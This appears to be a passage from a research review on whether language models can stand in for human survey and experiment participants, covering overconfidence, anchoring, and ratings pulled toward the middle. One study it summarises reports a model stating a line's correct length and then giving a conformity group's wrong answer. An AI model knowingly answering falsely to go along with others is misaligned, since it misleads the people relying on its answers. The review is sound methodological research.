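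*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* proposes a way around this, which was still being explored. A second model would estimate the probability that someone with the persona's background knows a given fact, and the simulated person would be allowed to use the fact with that probability. If the estimate for aluminium were 10%, nine out of ten simulated people would have to guess. Their guesses would also have to be distributed like human guesses, which is a separate problem.

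Models do make many mistakes when there is no fact to remember. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), models estimated the number of plastic disks in a jar in each of 14 photographs, with true numbers between 38 and 589. Their estimates became much more accurate when they discussed them in groups, and the average of 12 group estimates was more accurate than the average of 36 individual ones. Experiments with people have found the same pattern. This is encouraging for researchers who study how groups pool information, but people might misjudge the same jar by a different amount or in the other direction.

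### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008) distinguished three ways that people taking a quiz can be overconfident: overestimating their own scores, ranking themselves too high compared with others (overplacement), and being too certain that they know the truth (overprecision). Giving uncertainty ranges that are too narrow is a form of overprecision.

The most common measure compares people's confidence with their results. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, define it as:

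overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy

Suppose a woman answers ten questions. She is 90% confident in five answers and 60% confident in the other five, so her mean confidence is 75%. If six of her answers are right, she is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

This measure cannot separate overestimation from overprecision, because someone who is too sure of each answer will also expect too high a score. But a person can be overprecise without overestimating. Michael and colleagues give the example of a student who is convinced that she failed an exam she passed. She has underestimated her score, and she is too certain of the estimate.

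People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern known as the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is that confidence is only a rough guide to accuracy. People only partly notice when questions get harder or easier, so their confidence changes less than their accuracy does.

Moore and Healy extended this explanation to how people rank themselves. People know little about how well they did on a quiz and even less about how well others did, so both estimates shift toward an ordinary score, and the estimate for others shifts further. In this made-up example, everyone really gets the same score out of 10:

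| | Everyone's real score | Her estimate of her own score | Her estimate of others' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard quiz | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Easy quiz | 9 | 8 | 7 |

On the hard quiz, she overestimates her score but ranks herself below everyone else. She does the opposite on the easy quiz, underestimating her score but ranking herself above everyone else. A simulation that made her overconfident about both her score and her rank on both quizzes would get her ranking wrong on the hard quiz and her score estimate wrong on the easy one.

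### How confident models are in their own answers

Most studies measure whether a model is overconfident about its own answers. This is different from whether a model told to answer as a particular person shows that person's overconfidence. A model might be good or bad at predicting how sure a nurse in Ohio would be, regardless of how well calibrated it is about its own answers.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025, *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*) compared models with people on the same questions. To avoid using questions from the models' training data, they generated 10,000 new yes-or-no questions by applying rules of logic to facts from Wikidata, a public database. For example, if a writer lives in Kyoto and Kyoto is in Japan, the writer lives in Japan. Five models answered the questions and gave the probability that each answer was correct. The prompt asked for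 human-like reasoning but assigned no persona, so the study measures only the models' confidence in their own answers.

For the human benchmark, 588 people recruited online each answered ten questions from a checked subset of 2,000. The main results cover 545 of these people. The payment rules were designed so that people earned the most on average by reporting their confidence honestly.

| | Correct | Mean confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
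|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 70% | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 95% | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 94% | 26 |
| o1 | 81% | 96% | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 85% | 24 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62% | 95% | 33 |

A researcher using GPT-4o as a stand-in would have estimated people's accuracy almost exactly but overstated their overconfidence more than sixfold. Sun and colleagues excluded participants who often reported less than 50% confidence. Such reports make little sense on a yes-or-no question, since anyone who thinks their answer is probably wrong should switch. Including these participants would have lowered people's average confidence by about 1.5 points and slightly widened the gap between people and models.

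People's confidence also followed a different pattern. They put their chances of being right at 50:50 in about a third of their answers, and 54% of those answers were right. When they were completely sure, they were right only 81% of the time. GPT-4o was also right about 80% of the time when it was completely sure, but its accuracy fell to roughly 54% when its confidence fell to 90%. Across questions, the correlation between average human confidence and average model confidence was only 0.08, so model confidence provided almost no information about which questions people were unsure about.

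In a second experiment, which 1,364 people completed, some participants saw a model's answer and could then revise their own. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy by around 6 points but raised their confidence more, so their overconfidence grew by 4.2 points. When they also saw the model's stated confidence, their overconfidence grew by 7.6 points. If participants consult a chatbot while researchers are collecting human answers online as a benchmark, the "human" sample will become more overconfident and the models will look like better stand-ins than they are.

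The five models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, including several from 2025, on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% correct. One set asked them to guess a person's age at death from the person's sex and current age, and to state their confidence that the guess would fall within a given number of years of the truth. The real probabilities came from life tables. The models showed the hard-easy effect found in people, which is overconfidence on hard tasks and underconfidence on easy ones. When the guess had to be within one year, their average confidence was 34%, but the real probability was 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, their average confidence was 81%, but the real probability was 92%.

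Overconfidence was much weaker in the five reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. Their mean confidence on the life-expectancy questions was 53.5%, against a real probability of 54.2%. For the other six models, the figures were 66.5% and 52.8%. Some models may have learned the life tables in training, so the reasoning models could be less well calibrated on other subjects. But if a simulated sample seems to show human overconfidence only because the model is overconfident, the resemblance could disappear when the developer releases a better model.

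Models' uncertainty ranges also tend to be too narrow. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) asked for 99% ranges on questions requiring rough numerical estimates, and only 65% of the ranges contained the correct answer. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models for 95% ranges on population statistics such as disease prevalence. Depending on the model, between 9% and 44% of the ranges contained the correct figure. Both studies tested the models' own estimates.

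How the researcher asks can change the result as much as the choice of model. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested GPT-4o on two sets of 100 open-ended questions, one much harder than the other. When the model answered each question and then stated its confidence, it got 74% of the easier questions right with 77% confidence, and 31% of the harder ones right with 87% confidence. People's confidence normally falls on harder questions, though by less than their accuracy does, but the model's rose. They then showed the model ten questions at a time and asked how many it could answer correctly, without letting it answer them. Its confidence on the harder set fell to 25%, and its accuracy in a separate run was 36%, so it went from 56 points of overconfidence to 11 points of underconfidence.

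Their main experiment tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on physics, chemistry and biology questions at high-school, college and expert level. All three models tended to be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, but their confidence varied less with difficulty than people's does. The human figures came from Moore and Healy's study, whose original questions were unavailable, so the comparison can show only that the general patterns differ. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, could compare people and models question by question.

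### Does a persona bring the person's overconfidence with it?

Xu and colleagues also had the models answer as an expert, a layperson, a randomly chosen person, and people of various races, genders and ages. The models stated higher confidence as experts and lower confidence as laypeople, but were about equally accurate in every role. Llama 3 and Claude 3 were underconfident in all the demographic roles and less confident as women than as men, while GPT-4o's confidence barely changed. The results for race are harder to interpret, because the paper's introduction describes Asian personas as the most confident and its conclusion lists them among the personas that made models underconfident.

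Xu and colleagues come closer to testing whether simulated people are as overconfident as real ones, but they did not ask actual laypeople or experts how confident they were on these questions. In people, "overplacement" means overrating yourself compared with others, but Xu and colleagues measure it as the model's overconfidence in a role minus its overconfidence when it answers as itself. A high score for the expert role therefore means that the model overrates experts compared with itself.

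The persona changed the models' confidence but not their accuracy, and this alone can make overconfident people look underconfident. Suppose real laypeople get 40% of a set of questions right and are 55% confident, which makes them overconfident by 15 points. A model playing a layperson might match that confidence exactly but get 80% of the questions right, and the simulated laypeople would then appear underconfident by 25 points. The hyper-accuracy distortion thus carries over into studies of overconfidence even when the model predicts people's confidence perfectly. A researcher could instead combine the simulated confidence with real people's accuracy, but would need a human sample that had answered the same questions.

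In *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026), assigned personality traits also changed models' confidence. The models judged how relevant documents were and reported how confident they were in each judgment. Low conscientiousness and high neuroticism reduced their overconfidence. This does not show that careless or anxious people are better calibrated. To check whether the simulation is accurate, researchers would have to measure the same traits and the same kind of confidence in people.

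How overconfident a simulated respondent seems could depend on whether the prompt presents its answer as written by the model or by another person. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models gave more confidence to an answer presented as their own than to one presented as the user's. On questions with four options, only one of them correct, a model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. It added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the answers were presented as the model's own, and to between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's.

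*Twin-2K-500*, a dataset for building digital twins, already contains the human data needed for a direct test. Participants answered 42 questions from cognitive tests, then guessed how many they had got right and how many an average American would get right. Subtracting each person's actual score from the first guess gives that person's overestimation. The dataset measures overplacement more crudely, by subtracting the guess about others from the guess about oneself, so a person who is above average and knows it counts as overplacing herself.

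Researchers could have each person's twin answer the same 42 questions and guess its own score. They would need to compare the twin's score with the person's score, and separately its guess with the person's guess, because a twin that answered 41 correctly could overestimate its score by at most one, however overconfident the person was.

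## Anchoring: the same experiment can show it, miss it or reverse it

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known demonstration of anchoring in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked each participant whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

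Researchers usually measure the strength of such an effect with the anchoring index:

index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 20 ÷ 55, or 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. If the index is negative, people gave lower estimates after the high anchor than after the low one.

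Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, put the usual human index at 0.4 to 0.6. They tested 11 language models on 60 questions, such as how many fjords Norway has, asking each question 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one. The average index ranged from 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.62 for the small Llama 3.2 1B, with GPT-4o at 0.34. Several averages are close to the human range, but they don't show that the models anchor as much as people do, because Huang and colleagues dropped the minus sign from negative indices before averaging. A model with an index of 0.5 on half the questions and −0.5 on the other half would average 0.5, even though high anchors lowered its estimates as often as they raised them.

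### One experiment in 2,430 versions

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran an anchoring experiment on language models with every combination of six choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Model | Nine, from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families |
| Framing of the prompt | Human-like persona, incentive for accuracy, or none |
| Distance of the anchor | High, medium or low |
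| Delivery of the anchor | Comparison question, embedded in the text, or incidental mention |
| Question | Five estimation questions |
| Outliers | Included or excluded |

This makes 2,430 versions, each with its own anchoring index. The indices ranged from strongly negative, through zero, to above 1, whereas Vaccaro puts the typical human range at 0.3 to 0.6. Depending on which versions they reported, researchers could conclude that models anchor as people do, that they don't anchor at all, or that their answers move away from the anchor. Testing several models would not prevent this. Vaccaro points out that someone could truthfully report human-like anchoring in three models from different families after picking those results from a much larger set that mostly showed something else.

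Vaccaro presents the simulation as an illustration and takes no position on whether models really anchor. She does not rank the six choices by how much they mattered. The full range probably makes the results look more chaotic than they are. Each version used only one question, and human anchoring also varies from question to question. The ends of the range are the most extreme of 2,430 results, so they would be far apart even if most of the others were close together. Putting the same questions to people, with the same anchors and methods of delivery, would show how much of the spread is specific to models.

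The number of answer options, which Vaccaro did not vary, can reverse the effect by itself. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice ones and began each prompt with an irrelevant sentence about a slot machine stopping at some number. With nine options, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B's answers moved toward both the low and the high anchor on 66% of the questions. With two options, they did so on only 2%, and on average the low anchor raised the model's answers and the high anchor lowered them.

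### The case for preregistration

Vaccaro's remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they collect data. Many psychologists adopted it after a large project in 2015 repeated a set of published studies and found statistically significant results in only 36% of the repeats, compared with 97% of the originals. One reason for the drop was that the original researchers had often looked at the data before deciding which participants to exclude or which outcomes to report.

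Under Vaccaro's template, researchers running experiments on models specify the exact model version, the full wording of every prompt, the sampling settings and the rules for handling refusals. They must also disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Otherwise they could search until they found a combination that worked, then register only that one.

Horton and colleagues (2023) saw little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need preregistration more. Recruiting people is expensive, which limits how many versions of a human study anyone can try, while a researcher working with models can try hundreds and publish one. Publishing the code lets others repeat the final version but doesn't reveal the abandoned ones.

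She concedes that any single registered version is arbitrary. Researchers can instead register a set of models, prompts and settings, and a rule for combining the results. This would be a sensible precaution for silicon samples in general. It would prevent researchers from hiding unwelcome results, though two honest teams that registered different sets could still reach opposite conclusions.

### Has the model read about the experiment?

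Tversky and Kahneman's own question is especially prone to leakage, because a model could reproduce the medians of 25 and 45 from its training data. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) therefore left the question out of the main results and asked about other groups of countries, such as the Asian or French-speaking members of the United Nations.

For each of six small models, Valencia-Clavijo recorded the probability of every whole-number answer from 0% to 100% and calculated the average answer they implied. When the anchor rose from 10 to 65, the typical model's answer rose by 7 points, which corresponds to an index of 0.13. Answers also usually rose with other pairs of anchors 55 points apart, although Llama 2 7B's sometimes fell. Tversky and Kahneman's participants moved by 20 points, but the comparison is loose because the human figure comes from median answers to one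 question and the model figure comes from implied averages on five different questions. The models are also several years old, and the largest has only 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

Changing the question prevents a model from recalling the published answers, but the model might still recognise the type of experiment and produce the expected result. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested for this by naming the experiment in some prompts and presenting the same task as routine in others. It also paired each classic task with a counterpart that used invented content.

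The clearest signs of this problem came from repeating Solomon Asch's conformity experiment with language models. In the original, about a third of people go along with a group's obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never went along with the group when the prompt presented the task as routine, but did so 83% of the time when the prompt named the study. In some of these answers, it stated the correct length and then chose the group's answer. Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46% of trials when Bose named the study and gave the model an agreeable persona. The figure fell to 4% when invented content replaced the lines, so a researcher who had run only the original task would have reported a successful replication.

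Bose acknowledges that these results don't prove that the models recognised anything, because naming a conformity study may work as an instruction to conform, but the prompt produced the effect either way. In the anchoring test, which Bose ran only on gpt-oss-120B, naming the experiment made almost no difference, so reproducing a famous study's known result is an unlikely explanation.

### Known facts and invented ones

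Prior knowledge mattered far more. On general-knowledge questions, gpt-oss-120B's median index was exactly 0 in every condition. On questions about invented quantities, it was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model roughly repeated the anchor. That is not necessarily a mistake when the quantity is invented and the prompt gives no other information about it. People usually know something about a question without knowing the answer, and they move part of the way toward the anchor. Bose puts the human index at about 0.49. The model never moved part of the way in Bose's experiment, though none of the questions was designed to be partly familiar.

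Averages can hide this difference. If half of a questionnaire covered facts that the model knew and half covered invented quantities, the model's average index would be about 0.48, almost exactly the human figure, even though it ignored the anchor on half the questions and copied it on the rest.

A model's confidence may affect anchoring more than its accuracy does. Owusu and colleagues describe an earlier study by two of them, which found that models can resist anchors when they are confidently wrong and be swayed by them when they are accurate but unsure. Confidence here means how strongly the model's probabilities favour one answer, which can differ from the confidence it states. The hyper-accuracy distortion should therefore weaken anchoring too, because an anchor can do little to change the answer when a model assigns nearly all its probability to the correct one.

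### Random numbers, reliable sources and repeated estimates

Someone making an estimate should ignore a number from a wheel of fortune but give considerable weight to one from a reference book. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, compared these two kinds of anchor on 50 factual questions. The anchors were the true answer multiplied or divided by 1.5, and the prompts attributed the same number either to an unrelated random-number generator or to a reliable source.

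Jhang used logarithms to calculate the index so that questions with very large and small answers could be compared. If the true answer is 100, the anchors are 150 and 67. Estimates of 110 and 90 give an index of ln(110 ÷ 90) ÷ ln(150 ÷ 67), or 0.25.

The answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved little toward the random numbers. The index for gpt-oss-120B was 0.04, which fits Bose's result for known facts. For the much smaller Qwen3 8B it was 0.95, so the model nearly adopted numbers the prompt had described as random. The effect of changing the source also differed between models. Jhang dropped the planned statistical tests of anchoring for GPT-6.1 Sol and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash because pilot runs had shown that these models could already answer too many of the questions correctly.

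Jhang also tried to reduce anchoring by asking each model for five estimates with weights and taking the weighted average, because the average of several guesses by one person is often better than a single guess. This cut Qwen3 8B's index from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120B's from 0.04 to 0.20. Neither change was part of a planned test, and the planned test on Claude Sonnet 5.5 found no reliable difference. Qwen3 8B's new index is close to the 0.36 of Tversky and Kahneman's participants, which could mislead readers into thinking that the model anchored like a person, but it came from averaging five numbers that the model produced in one reply.

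Studies also disagree on whether reasoning before answering reduces anchoring. The two reasoning models that Huang and colleagues tested had the lowest anchoring indices of the 11 models. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, simulated haggling over second-hand goods and found that a seller's high opening price had less effect on buyers played by reasoning models. But reasoning models often also differ from other models in size and training.

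In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tried to isolate the effect of reasoning by comparing each reasoning model with a closely related model, or with the same model with reasoning switched off. The models answered short questions about management decisions, and longer reasoning did not reduce anchoring. Kraishan also counted reasoning tokens and found that GPT-5.1 used about 117 at each of three settings with nominal limits from 1,024 to 8,192. A researcher who relied on the settings would therefore have compared three identical conditions. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring in all five anchoring scenarios, but with so few scenarios, the result could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

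Anchoring was also the only one of the six biases in Kraishan's study that went in the same direction as in humans. Four of the other five, including framing and loss aversion, went in the opposite direction in all seven models. A researcher who tested only anchoring could therefore wrongly conclude that a model shares human biases in general.

### Where the effect sits inside a model

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for anchoring in people. People may start from the anchor and adjust too little, or the comparison question may bring to mind facts that fit the anchor. An index cannot show which process occurred in people or whether a model did anything similar, so some researchers have looked at the models' internal activity.

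Owusu and colleagues studied the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They paired each prompt that contained an anchor with a control prompt that had a string of Xs in place of the number. They measured how much the model favoured the correct option over the option that matched the anchor. The anchor reduced this preference in all four models.

To find out which parts of a model were responsible for the anchor's effect, they treated the model as a network of components connected by pathways. They ran the control prompt, kept the activity in a small set of pathways, and replaced the rest with activity from the anchored prompt. If the model still favoured the correct option as strongly as it had under the control prompt, those pathways accounted for the effect.

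Low and high anchors worked in much the same way within each model. They shared about two thirds of the most important 5% of pathways, and the pathways identified with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other. Instruction tuning changed which pathways mattered most. For low anchors in the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the model's own top 5% of pathways recovered 92% of the lost preference, while the top 5% from the instruction-tuned version recovered only 29%.

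The important pathways were in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models but in earlier layers of the Llama models. Huang and colleagues, using a related method, had found the effect mainly in early layers. These results come from small models, and the multiple-choice format may not reflect how a model produces a number freely. But if two language models can show the same kind of anchoring through different internal processes, a similar anchoring index for a model and a person is weak evidence that they reach their answers in the same way.

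A simulation could still be useful without sharing the human process, as long as it gave the right results in the conditions where researchers wanted to use it. The process matters when they go beyond those conditions. For example, a trainer who wants to reduce anchoring among engineers might first test a warning on simulated engineers. If the simulated engineers anchor for a different reason than real engineers do, the warning could work on them and fail on the real ones.

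### What a simulation would have to match

For a model to stand in for people, its anchoring effect has to match theirs in size and direction on each question, and its estimates have to match too. The human data for this comparison already exist in the Open Anchoring Quest dataset, which collects people's estimates from 96 studies. Owusu and colleagues took their questions from this dataset but used them only to study models. Because the dataset is public, models may have been trained on it, so researchers would also need some new questions.

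**Variation between people** is harder to check, because in the classic design each person sees only one anchor. Suppose everyone would say, without an anchor, that 35% of United Nations members are African. If everyone then moves 36% of the way toward the anchor, the estimates will be about 26% and 46%, and the index will be 0.36. Now suppose instead that 36% of people repeat the anchor and the rest ignore it. The index is still 0.36 when calculated from means, but it is 0 when calculated from medians, because the median person says 35% in both groups. A simulation could match either figure with the wrong mixture of people.

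Researchers could measure how easily each person is swayed by asking them many questions, some with high anchors and some with low ones. They could then test whether each person's digital twin is swayed to the same degree. Takenami and colleagues gave their simulated buyers random personality traits and found no significant correlation between these traits and how much the anchor affected the buyers. It is unclear whether this is a failure of the simulation, since studies of people have had mixed results on whether personality affects anchoring.

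To stand in for people, a model also has to respond to an anchor's relevance as they do. In a negotiation, the opening price contains some information about what the seller will accept, so a buyer who pays more after a high opening offer is not necessarily biased. When Takenami and colleagues told simulated buyers that the seller was using an anchoring tactic, the buyers recovered between a sixth and a half of what the tactic had cost them, depending on the model. That is realistic only if real buyers would recover a similar share after the same warning.

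An ideal estimator would ignore a random number and give a number from a reliable source the weight it deserves. A simulated respondent should instead give each number as much weight as people do, including the undeserved weight they give the random one. Jhang's design measures both weights, but only in models. To tell which model comes closest to people, researchers would have to ask people the same 50 questions, with the same two descriptions of where the number came from.

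## Ratings pulled toward the middle

Central tendency, unlike anchoring, can occur without the rater first seeing a number. Researchers use the term for several effects, and a simulation can reproduce one but miss another.

In classic laboratory experiments, people judging a series of lengths, weights or durations shift each estimate toward the average of the series. They overestimate short lines, for example, and underestimate long ones. The same line therefore gets a higher estimate among mostly long lines than among mostly short ones.

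Raters can also avoid the ends of a scale. A teacher who marks essays from 0 to 10 may never give a 0 or a 10, however bad or good the essays are. This pulls the marks toward the middle of the scale, whatever the quality of the average essay.

Under-dispersion means that simulated respondents differ from one another less than real people do, and it can occur anywhere on the scale. If real people's answers range from 6 to 10 and every simulated person answers 9, the simulated answers are far too similar but still near the top.

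### A simple model of shrinkage

One formula describes the basic pattern:

rating = w × true value + (1 − w) × middle

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. With w = 0.7 and a middle of 5, a true value of 1 becomes 2.2 and a true value of 9 becomes 7.8. Distances from the middle and the standard deviation both shrink to 70% of their original size, but the order of the ratings stays the same.

The middle is different for each effect. In the laboratory effect, it is the average of the series, so an object with a true value of 5 gets a 4.4 in a series that averages 3 and a 5.6 in one that averages 7. For a rater who avoids the ends of the scale, it is the scale's midpoint. For under-dispersion, the "true value" is a real person's answer, and the middle is the group's average answer.

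Shrinkage is sometimes the rational response to noisy information. Suppose someone estimates the lengths of lines from brief glimpses. An unusually high impression probably comes from a long line and an upward error together, so the best estimate is lower than the impression. If the errors are random, the weight that minimises the average squared error is:

w = variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors)

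If the standard deviation is 3 cm for the line lengths and 2 cm for the errors, w is 9 ÷ (9 + 4), or about 0.7. Shrinking the estimates with this weight cuts the average squared error from 4 cm² to about 2.8 cm². *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (Kim and Cho, 2026) uses a weight of the same form to estimate how many people in each age group and sex use various digital services. Groups with few respondents have noisier results, so their estimates move further toward the trend across all groups.

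There is no reason to shrink ratings toward the middle when the information is clear. There is less reason to do so when the midpoint of the scale is far from the average of the things being judged, or when errors at the ends of the scale are especially serious. Even sensible shrinkage makes extremes look rarer than they are, so a hospital that counted its severe cases from a best guess about each patient would find too few.

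### Scoring drawings of clocks

In the Clock Drawing Test, a screening test for cognitive impairment, patients draw a clock showing ten past eleven. A rater scores the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet score 597 drawings from a survey of older Americans. They used 100 drawings for each human-assigned score from 1 to 5, and the 97 available for 0. For comparison, they trained image-recognition models on other human-scored drawings from the same survey.

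GPT-5 came within one point of the human score on 92% of the drawings, about the same as the best trained model (91%). But when humans scored a drawing 0, GPT-5 often scored it 1 (57 of 97 drawings), and when they scored it 5, GPT-5 often scored it 4 (60 of 100).

The scale runs from 0 to 5, so any error on a drawing at either end must be toward the middle, which makes the comparison with the trained model more informative. GPT-5 erred toward the middle on 34.0% of all drawings, and the trained model did so on 25.6%. Gemini and Claude showed the same pattern more strongly, and GPT-5 showed it again on drawings by Thai patients.

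Each request contained only one drawing, so earlier drawings could not have influenced the models' scores. The models might have avoided the end scores, or they might have been unable to identify the drawings that deserved them. At the bottom of the scale, GPT-5 gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings that humans had scored 0 but to only two of those they had scored 1. It could distinguish these drawings to some degree, but used too strict a threshold for giving a 0. At the top, it gave a 5 to 22 of the drawings that humans had scored 5 and to 26 of those they had scored 4, so it seems to have been unable to distinguish the two groups. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence of reluctance, because the model was clearly able to give a 5, but a reluctant rater would still give more 5s to the better drawings.

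They also tried two changes to the prompt. One added 30 scored examples, five for each score. The other removed all medical language, in case terms such as "cognitive screening" were making the model's ratings cautious.

| GPT-5's prompt | Average error (points) | 0s scored correctly | 5s scored correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring guide only | 0.67 | 35% | 22% |
| Guide and 30 scored examples | 0.56 | 41% | 52% |
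| Guide without medical terms | 0.82 | 37% | 5% |

The examples helped mainly at the top of the scale, as one would expect if GPT-5 had lacked a clear standard for a 5. Removing the medical terms made the scores worse, so those terms probably did not cause the problem.

The harm depends on how a clinic uses the scores. Zhang and colleagues count a score of 3 or below as a sign of impairment, so turning a 0 into a 1 or a 5 into a 4 does not change the screening result. These errors would matter more to a doctor tracking a patient's decline. The study also cannot show whether the models give extreme scores less often than a typical clinician does, because Zhang and colleagues treat the human scores as correct. To test this, researchers would need to have several clinicians score the same drawings, then compare each clinician and each model with the consensus.

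### Middle scores for news and values

Models also seem to favour the middle when they rate political text, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five models rate the political leaning of 1,700 sentences from American news outlets, using 16 numerical scales. They divided each scale into three equal parts. Depending on the scale, the models placed 44% to 67% of the sentences in the middle part, compared with 19% for the human labels.

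Those labels, however, come from ratings of the news outlets, not of the individual sentences. A neutral sentence about a football match would count as right-leaning if a right-leaning outlet had published it. The models were also prompted to use the midpoint when a sentence's leaning was unclear. Much of the gap could therefore reflect correct answers.

The same models did not favour the middle when they rated film reviews. They placed 8% to 27% of the reviews in the middle part of the scale, somewhat fewer than human raters did. Their ratings of how toxic online comments were depended heavily on the numbers on the scale. On continuous scales centred on zero, they put about half of the comments in the top third, compared with 12% to 22% on scales without negative numbers. Jo and colleagues suggest that the models treated 0 as "not toxic". People also react to such labels. In a 1991 experiment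 that Jo and colleagues cite, respondents chose the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to 5 than when it ran from 0 to 10. A value of w measured on one topic and scale may therefore not apply to another.

Answering near the middle can also make a model look more representative than it is. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared answers from ten models, prompted without personas, with those of about 50,000 respondents to the European Social Survey. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large tended to answer at the midpoint and had the two highest scores for agreement with the public, 0.75 and 0.71. The other models scored between 0.58 and 0.70.

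Like the accuracy score in the first section's example, the measure of agreement gives a fairly high score to a model that always answers in the middle. The score for each question is one minus the distance between the model's answer and the person's, divided by the number of options. If people's answers are spread evenly over a five-point scale, a model that always answers 3 is off by 1.2 points on average and scores 0.76. A model that always answers 1 is off by 2 points on average and scores 0.60.

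### Milder employees with tidier minds

*Plausible but Not Valid* is a psychometric audit, a check of whether answers behave like measurements of real traits. It had 37 models answer questionnaires as Lithuanian employees. The human data came from 263 people who answered 68 questions about their work performance, engagement and attitudes to change. Each model received profiles of the same 100 employees, including details such as age, job level and sector, but not their answers. The prompt included a request for answers across the full scale because several models had defaulted to the middle in pilot runs.

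The simulated answers were still less extreme than the human ones. On average, the models chose the ends of the scale 22 percentage points less often than people did and the midpoint 17 percentage points more often. The standard deviation across one employee's answers was 0.79 points in the simulations and 1.19 among people. The simulated employees also differed too little from one another. The median model's answers had 55% of the human standard deviation on a typical performance question and 47% on a typical engagement question.

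Models' ratings can vary less than human ratings without being pulled toward the midpoint. When Kim and Cho simulated about 8,000 Koreans with each of two models, attitude scores from Gemini 3.5 Flash had 71% of the human spread, and those from EXAONE, a Korean model, had 85%. Gemini's average on the 1–5 scale was 2.54, further from the midpoint than the human average of 2.83, and it chose the top option in fewer than 0.5% of its answers. EXAONE's average was higher than the human one, at 3.03.

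The audit also tested what researchers would lose by using simulated employees instead of real ones. For each model, it fitted a regression to the simulated data to predict performance from attitudes and engagement, then used that regression to predict the performance of real employees. A regression trained on other real employees explained 28% of the variation (an R² of 0.28). Those trained on simulated employees had an average R² of −0.14, which is worse than guessing the average for everyone. Four of the 37 models matched the human figure, while 20 fell below zero. The simulated answers were about half a point too low overall, which may explain some of this failure. A regression whose predictions are consistently too high or too low can have a negative R² even if it ranks people correctly.

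Wrong rating levels cannot explain why the models' data showed relationships that the human data did not clearly support. Among the human employees, those with better attitudes to change were more engaged, and more engaged employees rated their performance higher. The audit estimated this indirect effect of attitudes on performance at 0.16 for people and 0.42 for the median model. It also checked seven other indirect effects for which the human data gave no clear evidence. Four were statistically significant in the models' pooled data. Pooling makes even tiny effects significant, so the results for single models are more informative. The median model produced two of the seven effects, even though it had only 100 simulated employees and the human sample had 263 real ones.

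By a common statistical standard, two thirds of the pairs of traits within a questionnaire overlapped too much to count as separate in the simulated data, compared with one third in the human data. Uniform shrinkage could not have caused this difference, because it leaves correlations unchanged, so the models must have removed some kinds of variation more than others. A real employee might meet every deadline, ignore her colleagues and be in a bad mood on the day of the survey. The audit suggests that a model may instead apply one impression, such as "hardworking", to every question. The answers fit this explanation, but the audit did not test it.

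A simple statistical model did as well as the best language model. It was fitted to data from the 163 employees whose profiles the audit had not used, and it scored 0.82 on an overall index of similarity to the human data. The language model scored 0.81, and the real answers of the 100 employees scored 0.89.

### Why simulated answers vary too little

Thin personas can make even a perfect forecaster's answers vary less than people's do. If the facts in a persona explain a share R² of the variance in people's answers, the standard deviation of the best guesses is √R² times that of people's answers. An R² of 0.30 gives a ratio of 0.55, which is what the median model had on performance questions. But age, job level and sector probably explain much less than 30% of the variance in how employees rate their own work, since giving the audit's statistical model the same profiles did not improve its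 overall score on new people. The language models' answers may therefore have varied more than the best guesses would, though still less than people's answers.

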